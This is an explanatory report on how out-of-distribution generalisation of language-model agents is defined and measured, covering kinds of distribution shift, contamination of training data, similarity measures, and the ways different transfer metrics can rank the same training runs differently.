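# Out-of-distribution evaluation of language-model agents in question answering, mathematics, code and interactive environments

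## What is an out-of-distribution test of an agent?

An out-of-distribution test measures how well a machine-learning system performs on cases that come from a different source than its training data. In statistics, a distribution describes how likely each possible case is. This report covers such tests for agents, which are language models that work on a task in steps, for example by searching the web for an answer or running errands in a simulated kitchen. Developers can often train an agent to do one kind of task almost perfectly, and they usually use an out-of-distribution test to find out whether it can also manage a different kitchen or a different kind of work.

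### The agent loop

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo et al., 2026) gives a standard formal description. The agent receives an instruction u. At each step t, it uses the instruction and the history s_t of its earlier actions and the resulting observations to produce an action a_t, which in practice is text containing some reasoning and then a command. The environment (the program that simulates a kitchen, shop or search engine) carries out the command and returns an observation o_t. This repeats until the agent finishes the task or reaches a limit on turns. The environment then assigns the whole episode a reward between 0 and 1.

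*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) includes a complete episode from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The agent is told to heat an egg and put it on a countertop, which it does in ten actions. It goes to the fridge, opens it, and sees a bowl, a pan, a plate and a potato. It finds no egg on the first countertop it checks and three on the second. It takes one, goes to the microwave, opens it, heats the egg, returns to the first countertop and puts the egg down. In training, success earned 10 points, failure earned nothing, and each invalid command lost 0.1 points. At each step, the model's prompt contained only the two most recent observations and actions and a list of valid commands. This prompt format is part of the harness, the program around a model that supplies its prompt, tools, memory and step limit.

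### Training, and changes that leave the model alone

A model is trained in several stages before it can do this. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of web pages, books and code, which gives it most of its general knowledge, such as where people keep eggs. The later stages are called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example solutions, such as transcripts of successful episodes. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts, and the training program makes the actions in well-rewarded attempts more likely.

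Xi and colleagues use a common reinforcement-learning method called GRPO, in which the model attempts the same task several times (eight, in their case). The program scores each attempt relative to the others:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight attempts succeed and get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, the successes score about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6. If all eight succeed, they all get the same score, and the model learns nothing from the task.

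Developers can also improve an agent without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) compares methods that rewrite the prompt, the wider context or written descriptions of skills with one that revises the whole harness. Other agents store records of past episodes and look up similar ones for each new task, as in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026).

These changes need testing on unfamiliar tasks as much as training does, because a prompt can fit one set of tasks too closely. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), agents rewrote their own harness, starting from 49 lines of code. Five benchmarks (standard task sets with fixed scoring) guided the rewriting. On new tasks from those benchmarks, harnesses written by two models gained 5.26 and 4.95 points on average. On four benchmarks not used in the rewriting,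 the gain was 1.58 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) reports a similar gap for agents that keep lessons from their failures. With one such method, a 27-billion-parameter model repaired more of its failed ALFWorld tasks on a retry than a 4-billion-parameter model did, but its success on held-out tasks fell.

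### Ordinary tests and shifted tests

The usual way to test a model is to shuffle the available items, set some aside, and train it on the rest. The items set aside are held-out, meaning that the model never trains on them, but they are still in-distribution because they were chosen at random from the same pool as the training items. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, note that for decades researchers required little more of a test set than this. Scores on such tests rose very fast. On GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks from 2018, they went from between 60 and 70 to above 90 in less than a year. Meanwhile, studies repeatedly found that models with excellent scores relied on shortcuts that worked only when the test data had the same quirks as the training data.

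A shifted test deliberately draws its items from a different distribution from the training data. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that no model can generalise to test data that bear no resemblance to its training data, and that a single model can hardly handle even all reasonable shifts. A score on a shifted test is therefore evidence about that shift, and much weaker evidence about others.

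The basic kinds of shift are easiest to state in symbols. Let x be the input and y the correct output. The probability of meeting a given pair splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

Here p(x) describes which inputs turn up, and p(y | x) describes which output is right for a given input. If both factors are the same in training and testing, the test is in-distribution. If only p(x) changes, the change is called covariate shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an image classifier trained on pictures of dogs on grass and tested on a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The picture is unusual, but "dog" is still the right label. If p(y | x) changes, the same input calls for a different output. This is usually called concept shift, though Hupkes and colleagues call it label shift and Tamang and colleagues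 call it semantic shift. Both factors can also change together.

For an agent, x can stand for the instruction plus the history so far, and y for an action that leads towards success. Moving the egg task to a kitchen with a different layout is then an example of covariate shift. The agent reads descriptions it has never seen, but it still has to open closed fridges and can still heat eggs in a microwave.

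Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, give an example of the other kind, using agents that type commands into a computer terminal. They took a successful run, identified a condition it had relied on, such as permission to write to the folder /workspace, and changed the machine so that the condition no longer held. The instruction and the grading stayed the same. They kept an altered task only if the old reference solution now failed and a revised one passed, so a drop in score could not come from tasks that had become impossible. On their largest test set, of 140 task pairs, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. GPT-5.5, which did best on the original tasks, fell from 97.0% to 74.5%.

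*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) changes the tools themselves. It gives them meaningless names, so an agent has to find out by trial what each one does. It then reassigns some of the names between tasks, so a call that used to read a file might now do something else. Across 15 models, reassignment reduced the average share of five-task episodes completed in full from 32% to 23%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share fell from 45% to zero, while Claude Sonnet 5 completed every episode with or without reassignment. Giving four models a persistent memory for notes raised their completion rate under reassignment by an average of 14 percentage points.

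In language models, a sentence in the prompt can turn concept shift into a milder kind of shift. Hupkes and colleagues explain that if the input states which task or domain applies, the old and new answers no longer belong to the same input x. Consistent with this, Singh and colleagues found that agents recovered a substantial part of their lost performance when told what had changed on the machine, but not how to respond. The model still has to act on what it reads. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), a model trained with supervised fine-tuning tended to keep calling tools by their old names after a renaming, whereas one trained with reinforcement learning switched to the new names in some cases.

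The symbols fit agents only roughly. An agent's choices determine what it sees next, so two agents in the same kitchen face different inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) raises this difficulty for interactive language models in general. Once the write to /workspace has failed, the error message is part of the history, so every later input is also new. Researchers also disagree about which training data should count as the reference, because *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) and others find it hard to say what is truly new to a model pretrained on so much text.

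### Four task families and how they are scored

Most of the tests in this field belong to one of four broad families.

**Question answering.** A typical source of questions is HotpotQA, a set of about 113,000 based on Wikipedia. According to *RSIFlow* (2026), they require combining evidence from several passages. To answer a question such as "In which country was the director of this film born?", the agent has to find the director and then the birthplace. A program compares the answer with a reference, either by exact match or, as in *GenMem* (2026), by F1, which gives credit for overlapping words. If the reference is "New York City" and the agent answers "New York", precision is 1 because every word in the answer is in the reference, recall is 2/3 because the answer contains two of the reference's three words, and F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.8.

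**Mathematics.** Many studies use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition with 30 problems a year. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so, as *Exploring Information Seeking Agent Consolidation* (2026) observes, there is no ambiguity about whether an answer is correct. A far easier problem in the same format would be "How many positive integers below 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5?", to which the answer is 400. The model writes out its reasoning and puts the final number in a marked box, and the scoring program checks only the number in the box.

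**Code.** LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming contest problems. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) uses a version with 1,055 problems. A simple problem might be to write a program that reads a list of numbers and prints the length of the longest stretch without a repeat. The scorer runs the submitted program on test inputs that the model has not seen and checks the output. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows six seconds per submission, so a correct but very slow program fails.

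**Interactive environments.** In a test item such as the egg task, the agent is scored on the final state of the simulated world, regardless of how it got there. Some environments also give partial credit. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) splits "put a hot potato on the countertop" into three conditions: something has been heated, a potato is on the countertop, and a heated potato is on the countertop. An agent that puts down a cold potato gets a third of the credit.

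| Task family | Knowledge needed | What the agent can do | Typical length | What the scorer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Facts about people, places and works | Search, answer | A few turns | Answer text against a reference |
| Mathematics | Competition mathematics | Write one response | One step | Final number |
| Code | Algorithms and a programming language | Submit a program | One step in contest problems, many in software repair | Output on unseen test inputs |
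| Interactive environments | How everyday objects behave | Give commands (13 kinds in ALFWorld) | Ten to fifty steps | Final state of the world |

These differences are why studies combine families. Suppose an agent improves on new household tasks after training on old ones. It may have become better at planning, or it may have learned ALFWorld's command syntax and where objects are usually found. A test with different commands, facts and scoring helps to distinguish these explanations. *MAS-Loop* (2026), for instance, draws its training tasks from ALFWorld, HotpotQA and competition mathematics, and its held-out tests include a simulated laboratory, difficult web research and graduate-level science questions. Mathematics and code can also be used to check whether specialised agents have kept their general reasoning ability. *Exploring Information Seeking Agent Consolidation* does this by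 testing search agents on AIME and LiveCodeBench.

### One household agent, four tests

ALFWorld has six task types: placing an object, placing two, examining one under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling one before placing it. To illustrate the range of possible shifts, suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to train an agent on every type except cooling, which leaves 3,020 of the 3,553 training tasks. The developer then tests the agent in four settings.

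One kind of test gives the agent familiar chores in rooms where the furniture and layout differ from those in training. Shridhar and colleagues built a test set of this kind and called it out-of-distribution. Only the input distribution, p(x), changes, and it changes little because the commands and goals are familiar from training.

An out-of-distribution test can give the agent a new type of task. For example, an agent trained to take eggs to the microwave may be asked to cool one, which means taking it to the fridge instead. The agent may already know the kitchen, and only one word in the instruction indicates that the task has changed.

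*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) simulates elementary-school science in ten connected locations, with 30 tasks on topics from melting to genetics. In one task, the agent must find out whether a metal fork conducts electricity. It fetches the fork from the kitchen, carries it to a workshop, and wires it into a circuit with a battery and a light bulb. It then puts the fork in a blue box if the bulb lights up, or a green box if it does not. Searching rooms and carrying objects will be familiar from ALFWorld's household tasks. But some commands differ ("pick up" instead of "take … from"), and the correct last step depends on the result of an experiment, which no household task required.

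Problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, have numerical answers and involve no rooms, objects or commands. Skills specific to household tasks can't help with them, so a rise over the model's score before household training would have to come from something general, such as more careful step-by-step reasoning or more reliable use of the answer format. A fall would suggest that the household training had reduced the model's existing mathematical ability.

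## Out of distribution relative to which data?

A test is out of distribution only relative to some body of data, so the label has no definite meaning until someone names the data. An AIME problem is unlike anything in a reinforcement-learning run on household chores, but it is much less unusual relative to the model's pretraining data, because the web contains many competition problems and worked solutions. The claim that a household agent improved "out of distribution" on AIME is modest if the reference data are the chores, but very strong if they also include the pretraining data.

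Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, build this dependence into their definition. Each training stage k has its own distribution, and an input x is out-of-distribution with respect to that stage if it is sufficiently unlikely under it, for example if

p_k(x) < τ_k

where τ_k is a threshold that the evaluator chooses. A coding request in an odd format might be ordinary by the standards of pretraining and unusual by those of supervised fine-tuning. If the model fails on it, the likely fault is in following the instruction, and more knowledge would not help.

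Applying the definition requires access to the data. Wang, Liu and colleagues call a reference distribution fully observable when a representative sample is available, partially observable when only summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset is available, and unobservable when there is no sample. The pretraining data of proprietary models are often partially observable or unobservable.

### The post-training set

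Researchers who train an agent themselves usually take their own training tasks as the reference data, because they have a complete copy of them. For example, Xi and colleagues trained a model in ALFWorld and count WebShop, a simulated online shop, as unseen. Under this convention, WebShop is unseen even if the model read thousands of real shopping pages in pretraining.

Even the post-training set can be hard to pin down, because post-training often has several stages. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four environments at a time (WebShop, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban) and tested it in the other three. The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or ScienceWorld, so its scores there had no room to fall. The researchers therefore gave it 20 steps of reinforcement learning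 in WebShop, which raised its success rate there to 34.4%, and used the result as a starting point. For a second starting point, they fine-tuned the model on expert demonstrations from ScienceWorld, mixed with its own episodes from ALFWorld and WebShop. In a later run on Sokoban, WebShop counts as unseen although the model had already been trained there. This earlier training affected the results, as scores stayed stable in environments that the fine-tuning had covered and dropped significantly in others.

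In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) define in-distribution relative to the data used in on-policy distillation, where a student model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher's predictions at each step. They faced a related difficulty in deciding which public mathematics benchmarks resembled those data. They trained three teachers with reinforcement learning and counted a benchmark as in-distribution if every teacher scored above 97% of the original model's score on it. GSM8K and MATH500 met this criterion, while AMC23 and the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025 did not. Thresholds of 95%, 96% and 98% gave the same division.

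The researchers acknowledge that this rule describes how well a benchmark fits the teachers' training and cannot establish what data the model was pretrained on. The rule is also partly circular, because it labels benchmarks as out-of-distribution when narrow training hurts performance on them. The average loss of 8.56 percentage points on those benchmarks among students trained on the same narrow data is therefore less surprising than it looks.

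### Everything the model was trained on

Computer vision has a well-documented example of reference data growing to include the web. Researchers used to train image classifiers mainly on photographs and test them on sketches and paintings. CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images, did far better on such tests, and many took this as evidence of out-of-distribution generalisation. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues checked how many sketches and paintings were in the web data (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They labelled 19,000 random images from a collection of 200 million, used some of them to train classifiers that separate photographs from artistic renditions, and found at least 16 million renditions, or 7.9% of the collection. The same method found 0.4% in ImageNet, the older training set.

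An earlier study removed training images very similar to the test items, and CLIP still performed well. But at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore distinguish sample contamination (copies of particular test items) from domain contamination (other material of the same kind). When they trained CLIP on 57 million images their classifier had identified as photographs, it did noticeably worse on renditions. The same problem arises with text. A developer who deletes this year's AIME problems from a model's training data still leaves decades of similar ones.

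Yu and colleagues conclude that a score on a shifted test may reflect the distance between the test and all the training data combined, including pretraining. They cite studies in which freezing a pretrained network and training only a simple final layer sometimes worked better than updating the whole network. This suggests that much of the measured robustness came from pretraining. Collecting new test items helps for a while. ObjectNet, an image test set, was built from new photographs so that no existing model could have seen them, but a web crawler can add such photographs to the next training set.

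### What developers saw and what the agent remembers

A system can also benefit from data it never trained on. Suppose an engineer studies 1,000 examples and then writes a classifier as a list of fixed rules. The classifier has not learned from any examples, but those 1,000 would still be a poor test of it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) uses this kind of case to distinguish system-centric generalisation, which concerns situations new to the system, from developer-aware generalisation, which concerns situations new to both the system and its developer.

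For agents the difference can be large, because developers write prompts, tools and procedures. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) examines STeP, then the leading agent on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of websites such as Reddit and GitLab. STeP completed 35.8% of the tasks, more than double the rate of the best baseline agent in the original WebArena paper. Its developers had written procedures for the benchmark's tasks. To find a user's profile, for example, the agent added "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address, a method that would fail if the site changed its address format. Such procedures suited the developers' goal of solving tasks known in advance, but they made the score a poor guide to performance on other websites.

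Choosing a model by its test score can also leak information. If researchers save ten checkpoints during training and report the one with the highest test score, the test has influenced the result even though no test item entered the training data. Yu and colleagues list this practice, known as oracle model selection, as a source of leakage. Liu and colleagues avoided it by averaging the last four checkpoints of each run. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the scoring rule as part of the evaluation distribution too, because developers can tune a model to it.

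For an agent with memory, the reference set must also include what the memory contains. Suppose the household agent trained without cooling tasks has in its memory a transcript of someone cooling a potato. Cooling an egg is then a familiar type of task for the agent as a whole, even though its weights were never trained on one. If the agent also saves its experience during the test, the reference set grows with every task, so the fiftieth task is less new than the first. An evaluator can clear the memory before each task, or report its contents and the order of the tasks.

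### A ladder of novelty

Tests can differ greatly in how much they change from the same reference data. When the reference is training on household tasks, the levels of change are the four tests described earlier, plus new difficulty.

| What is new | Example | What stays familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | Heating an egg in a different kitchen | Goal pattern, commands and rules |
| Task type | Cooling an egg, with no cooling in training | Commands, rooms and most objects |
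| Difficulty | Finding an egg hidden in one of many closed cupboards | Commands and rules, and often the goal pattern |
| Environment | Testing a fork's conductivity in ScienceWorld | Reading descriptions and acting in steps |
| Task family | Solving an AIME problem | Language and general reasoning |

The order is only approximate. Xi and colleagues divided tasks into easy and hard by how often a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved them in eight attempts before training, so "hard" means hard for that model. They then trained the same model on the easy tasks. Its score on hard WebShop tasks rose from 17.4 to 77.5, close to the 81.4 it reached after training on hard tasks. In TextCraft, a game about crafting items, its score on hard tasks rose from 16.0 to 47.4, compared with 57.3 after training on hard tasks. The change in difficulty therefore mattered less in WebShop than in TextCraft.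 Gains in unseen environments were generally much smaller.

Combinations of familiar skills have no obvious place on the ladder. Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained a student model on coding and, separately, on questions about long documents. It improved on benchmarks of each skill, but on a task that required understanding code in a long context, it did about as well as the original model and worse than either teacher model.

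*AI Agents That Matter* proposes that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more its held-out tasks should differ from its training tasks. Testing an agent built for one fixed kind of problem requires only new samples, but testing one meant for any task on the web requires new tasks, and testing a fully general one requires new domains. Of 17 agent benchmarks the paper examined in 2024, five had held-out sets at the level this requires or plans for them, including only one of the eight benchmarks meant to cover a whole domain.

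### Definitions and axes

Liu and colleagues express two of these levels in terms of sets. Let T_i be the tasks of environment e_i. For in-domain evaluation, the researchers divide each environment's tasks into two parts with nothing in common:

T_i = T_i^train ∪ T_i^val, with T_i^train ∩ T_i^val = ∅

They train on the first part and test on the second. For cross-domain evaluation, they divide the environments themselves. If I^train and I^eval are the sets of environments used for training and testing, the condition is

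I^train ∩ I^eval = ∅

In a run trained on Sokoban, I^train contains only Sokoban and I^eval contains the other three environments.

The condition guarantees that the sets are separate, but they can still require some of the same skills, as ALFWorld and ScienceWorld do. Deciding what counts as a separate environment also takes judgement. Liu and colleagues count a move from Amazon to eBay as in-domain generalisation, but others could reasonably treat the two sites as separate environments.

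Hupkes and colleagues offer a fuller description, with five axes on which any generalisation test has a position.

**Motivation** is the reason for the test. It can be practical (where will the model work?), cognitive (does it generalise as people do?), intrinsic (has it learned the intended task?) or related to fairness.

**Generalisation type** is the ability being tested. Compositional tests recombine known elements, and structural tests use new grammatical forms. Other tests measure transfer across tasks, languages or domains. Robustness tests check whether a model relies on misleading patterns in its training data.

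**Shift type** describes which probabilities change. Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, label (concept) shift changes the probability of outputs given inputs, and full shift changes both. Two more categories cover studies with several shifts and studies that assume a shift without verifying it.

**Shift source** is how the two datasets came to differ. Researchers may use datasets that already differ, split one natural dataset by a chosen property, generate one of the two datasets, or generate both.

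**Shift locus** is the pair of stages between which the data change, such as pretraining and testing, or fine-tuning and testing.

Two agent tests show how the scheme works. Neither study classifies itself this way, and some entries are arguable.

| Axis | WebShop, easy to hard tasks | Sokoban to ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Practical | Practical |
| Generalisation type | No exact match; closest to across tasks | Across domains and tasks |
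| Shift type | Covariate | Full, or covariate if the prompt explains the new task |
| Shift source | One task set, split by the model's success rate | Separately built environments |
| Shift locus | Fine-tuning to test | Fine-tuning to test |

The scheme was designed for language processing and has no category for difficulty, which is a gap when it is applied to agents. Its most useful axis here is probably the locus, which requires researchers to state the reference data.

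### Is the label still useful?

Some researchers doubt that the label "out-of-distribution" is very informative for language models. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between in- and out-of-distribution as blurry for these models because their training corpora are so broad. When a company also keeps its corpus secret, outsiders cannot check whether a test is new. Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 619 experiments and found that a growing share assumed a distribution shift without verifying it, mostly in tests of pretrained models without further training. Taken to its extreme, this objection makes the term nearly meaningless, since any test might be close to something in the pretraining data.

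The objection applies less to comparisons of the same starting model on the same test before and after post-training, because both results share the same pretraining data. Hupkes and colleagues note that researchers can still monitor how fine-tuning data relate to test data, though few did so. They also suggest learning from experiments with human adults, whose earlier experience researchers can't control either.

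With suitable controls, such a comparison isolates the effect of the training but does not show how the training produced it. A higher AIME score after training on household tasks could mean that the model reasons better, or that it makes better use of solutions it had already memorised. Distinguishing between these explanations requires some knowledge of the pretraining data.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call for strict separation of training and test data, verified on open corpora. "True hold-out has never been tried," they write. They studied Olmo 3, a model with public training data whose developers had filtered out benchmark items. One of its reinforcement-learning datasets still contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark. The developers have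 since corrected this. Items with the same content in different words were also widespread. In controlled experiments, training on such items could raise scores on other items from the same benchmark.

Checking for strict separation takes a lot of computation and is possible only for models with open training data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo's post-training data but only 1% of its pretraining data. For Qwen models, whose data are closed, they compared clean and contaminated runs from the same starting model so that any earlier exposure would affect both. This reasoning supports the post-training comparison as a way to measure the effect of a training run, but a claim that a model can handle something unlike anything in its training data requires strict separation.

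*OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, concludes with 95% confidence that, for at least 90% of open models, the training corpus overlaps with a set of its unusual images by no more than 5%. It uses this result to argue that its test is also new to closed models, but outsiders cannot check that extrapolation directly.

### Measuring distance

Checking for separation requires a measure of how similar two pieces of text are. The simplest is n-gram overlap, which looks for shared runs of n words. The developers of GPT-3 used runs of 13. N-gram overlap catches copies but misses paraphrases. For example, "heat an egg and put it on the countertop" and "warm an egg, then place it on the kitchen counter" share no run longer than three words. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters, most of which match text, to semantic duplicates they had found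 in Olmo's data. Together, the filters removed 10.87% of the duplicates of CodeForces programming problems and 0.57% of the duplicates of problems in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

Embedding similarity can detect paraphrases. A model turns each text into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity:

similarity(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

But texts can be close because they share a topic. Among the closest matches that Spiesberger and colleagues sampled, 60–85% of pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were true duplicates, while almost none of the least similar pairs were. Many of the puzzles closest to ZebraLogic's were much easier. Checking only the closest match can also miss duplicates. It was a duplicate for 28.4% of CodeForces problems, but 75.9% had a duplicate among the closest hundred matches in at least one training dataset. A language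 model made the final judgements, and it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs that people had labelled as partial duplicates. For agents, text similarity may also be the wrong measure, since Liu and colleagues found that it was not a primary factor in transfer between environments.

A third measure is likelihood under the model itself. *AP-OOD* (2026) describes a simple version, the average surprise over the L tokens (words or parts of words) of an output y, given an input x:

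−(1/L) Σ log p(y_l | y_<l, x)

The average negative log-probability of a text's tokens measures how unpredictable the text is to a model. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the score is about 1.04 with natural logarithms. Higher scores mean less predictable text. Computing the score requires no access to the training corpus, but it doesn't show whether the text appeared in training. A new sentence in plain English may score low, and an odd product code may score high even in a familiar shopping task.

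All three measures can miss a change in the rules. Singh and colleagues altered the machines but not the instructions, so every measure would give the same result as before, and the difference appears only when the agent acts.

*At the Edge of Understanding* looks inside the model instead. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to reconstruct the model's internal activity from a small number of active features. An unusual input should be harder to reconstruct, or should activate more and rarer features. The score combines both:

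F(x) = |x − x̂|² / s + Σ z_i log((1 − p_i) / p_i)

Here x is the model's internal activity, x̂ the reconstruction, s the median error on the autoencoder's training data, z_i the strength of feature i, and p_i how often that feature is active in those data. A feature active half the time adds nothing to the score, while one active 1% of the time adds about 4.6 times its strength. The reference data are therefore the autoencoder's training data. The autoencoder used for a Llama model was trained on a million chat conversations, so a high score could mean that a text is unusual for a chat, even if it was common in Llama's pretraining data.

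### Models trained from scratch

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by training a small model from scratch on data they control. *At the Edge of Understanding* trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on simple stories written by GPT-4, then tested it on stories with typos. The researchers expected the original stories to contain essentially no typos, so misspelled words would be new to the model. Because the model read text one character at a time, a typo could not change how the text was split into tokens. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30% more features were active in one of the model's layers than for clean text.

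Wang, Zhou and colleagues built a similar case for mathematics. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 operations, and used reinforcement learning to train a teacher on problems with 11 to 14. Problems with 15 to 17 operations were outside both ranges by construction. A student started from the same pretrained model and learned from the teacher, also on problems with 11 to 14 operations. The researchers measured how much of the teacher's improvement it acquired:

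(student − base) / (teacher − base)

The ratio was about 96–104% for problems in the pretraining range, 93–96% for those in the post-training range, and 76–86% for the longest problems. The student had learned most, but not all, of what the teacher could do beyond its training range.

In these experiments, it is clear which tests are out of distribution because the models were trained on such narrow data, but that also limits what the results can show. Testing a small model trained only on children's stories or artificial arithmetic cannot show how broad pretraining helps an agent in an unfamiliar environment. The shifts are narrow too, since a problem with 17 operations is a longer version of one with 14. Hupkes and colleagues found very few studies that compared results on generated data with results on natural data. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues moved to an 8-billion-parameter model and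 public benchmarks, they could no longer count operations to decide what was new, and had to rely on the 97% rule.

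## How is transfer turned into a number?

Transfer is the change that training causes in an agent's score on tasks outside the training set. To measure it, researchers need scores on those tasks from before and after training. They usually also have before and after scores on tasks similar to the training tasks. They can combine these four scores in several ways, and the method they choose can determine which training method looks best.

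### Measures built from four scores

Let I₀ and I₁ be an agent's in-distribution scores before and after training, and O₀ and O₁ its out-of-distribution scores.

The **raw score**, O₁, is what a user of the finished agent cares about. It does not measure what the training contributed, since a strong model can still score well after training that harmed it.

The **gap**, I₁ − O₁, measures how much worse the agent does on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones. It is zero for an agent that fails at everything, and it can widen while an agent improves on both kinds of task. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, supervised fine-tuning on some of ALFWorld's task types raised an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model's success on those types from 8.2% to 98.6%, and on the held-out types from zero to 34.4%. The gap therefore grew from 8.2 to 64.2 points.

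The **gain**, O₁ − O₀, is the measure closest to the definition of transfer. Its possible size depends on the starting score, O₀, because a model that starts at 95% can gain at most 5 points and one that starts near zero can lose almost none.

The **share retained** is the out-of-distribution gain divided by the in-distribution gain, (O₁ − O₀) / (I₁ − I₀). For the Ministral model this is 34.4 / 90.4, or 38%. The share is unstable when the in-distribution gain is small, and it is positive if both scores fall.

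**Relative change** is (O₁ − O₀) / O₀, so a rise from 2% to 4% counts as 100%, and a rise from 50% to 52% counts as 4%. The result also depends on which score is used as the baseline, O₀. Liu and colleagues use relative change to compare training an agent in WebShop with and without irrelevant text added to what the agent reads. The agent's three held-out scores summed to 53.1 with the added text and 39.8 without it, an improvement of 33.4%. But they summed to 54.0 before this training, so the added text only prevented most of the loss.

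A success rate cannot fall by more than 100%, so any larger published figure is an error. Liu and colleagues report a fall of 216.5% for an agent trained in Sokoban without step-by-step reasoning. Its held-out scores sum to 42.8, compared with 67.0 with reasoning, so their formula gives a fall of 36%.

### Ranks and the transferability index

Ranking agents keeps a large change in one environment from dominating an average. In each held-out environment, Liu and colleagues rank the agents that did not train there, counting scores less than half a point apart as ties. They add up each agent's ranks, and the lowest sum is best. This method discards the size and direction of the changes. Their agent trained in ScienceWorld came first or tied for first in all three other environments, for the best possible sum of 3, even though its success rate had fallen in all three (from 21.9% to 19.8%, 38.3%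 to 35.8%, and 14.1% to 12.0%). An agent's sum also depends on which other agents are included, since adding one can change the ranks of the others.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, propose a transferability index for models trained on mathematics. They sort benchmarks into groups and average the relative changes within each group g:

ΔR_g = average over benchmarks in g of (trained score − base score) / base score

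The index compares another group with mathematics:

TI = 100 × ΔR_other / ΔR_math

An index above zero counts as positive transfer. The index has the weaknesses of both relative change and share retained, as one of the paper's own results shows. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was fine-tuned on mathematics solutions that a larger model had written without extended reasoning. Its average relative gain in mathematics was small, at 18%. In the group of other reasoning tasks, it gained 14% on science questions and lost 21% on coding and 7% on medical questions, but its score on a planning benchmark rose from 10.7 to 69.3, a relative gain of 548%. The group average is therefore about 134%, and the index is 741.5. Without the planning benchmark, the index would be about −25.

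The same benchmark dominates their comparison of training methods on this group. They report an index of 79.6 for reinforcement learning and 68.6 for fine-tuning on long reasoning traces, but recalculating from the scores in their table gives about 84 and 86, which reverses the order. Their figures for non-reasoning tasks are consistent with the scores, and reinforcement learning is clearly ahead on those tasks, at 29.3 against −41.2 for fine-tuning.

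### One set of results, three winners

Xi and colleagues trained Qwen models in one of five environments at a time and tested each model in all five. Training in WebShop raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score there from 15.30 to 87.86, a gain of 72.56 points. Its score also rose by 2.18 points in SearchQA (question answering with a search engine), 4.00 in TextCraft, 9.87 in ALFWorld and 9.08 in BabyAI (a grid world). The average of these four gains, which Xi and colleagues give as 6.29 points, is about 9% of the gain in WebShop.

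An average can also hide a serious failure. The 7-billion-parameter model trained in BabyAI lost only 3.23 points on average in the other environments, but its WebShop score fell from 28.59 to 10.25, while its scores in TextCraft and ALFWorld rose slightly.

The table below shows the measures for all five 7-billion-parameter agents. The relative change compares the sum of each agent's held-out scores with the untrained model's sum in the same environments.

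| Trained in | Raw held-out average | Gap | Held-out gain | Share retained | Relative change | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 44.3 | 42.2 | +4.75 | 8% | +12% | 7 |
| SearchQA | 44.9 | 1.3 | +5.91 | 40% | +15% | 10 |
| TextCraft | 45.0 | 35.9 | +6.65 | 14% | +17% | 8 |
| ALFWorld | 43.2 | 48.8 | +3.13 | 5% | +8% | 13 |
| BabyAI | 26.8 | 62.0 | −3.23 | −15% | −11% | 11 |

TextCraft training produced the largest held-out gain, SearchQA training produced the largest held-out gain as a share of the gain in the training environment, and WebShop training had the best sum of ranks. SearchQA's share is the largest mostly because the agent improved by only 14.93 points on SearchQA itself. The sum of ranks also places BabyAI training, which lowered held-out scores on average, ahead of ALFWorld training, which raised them.

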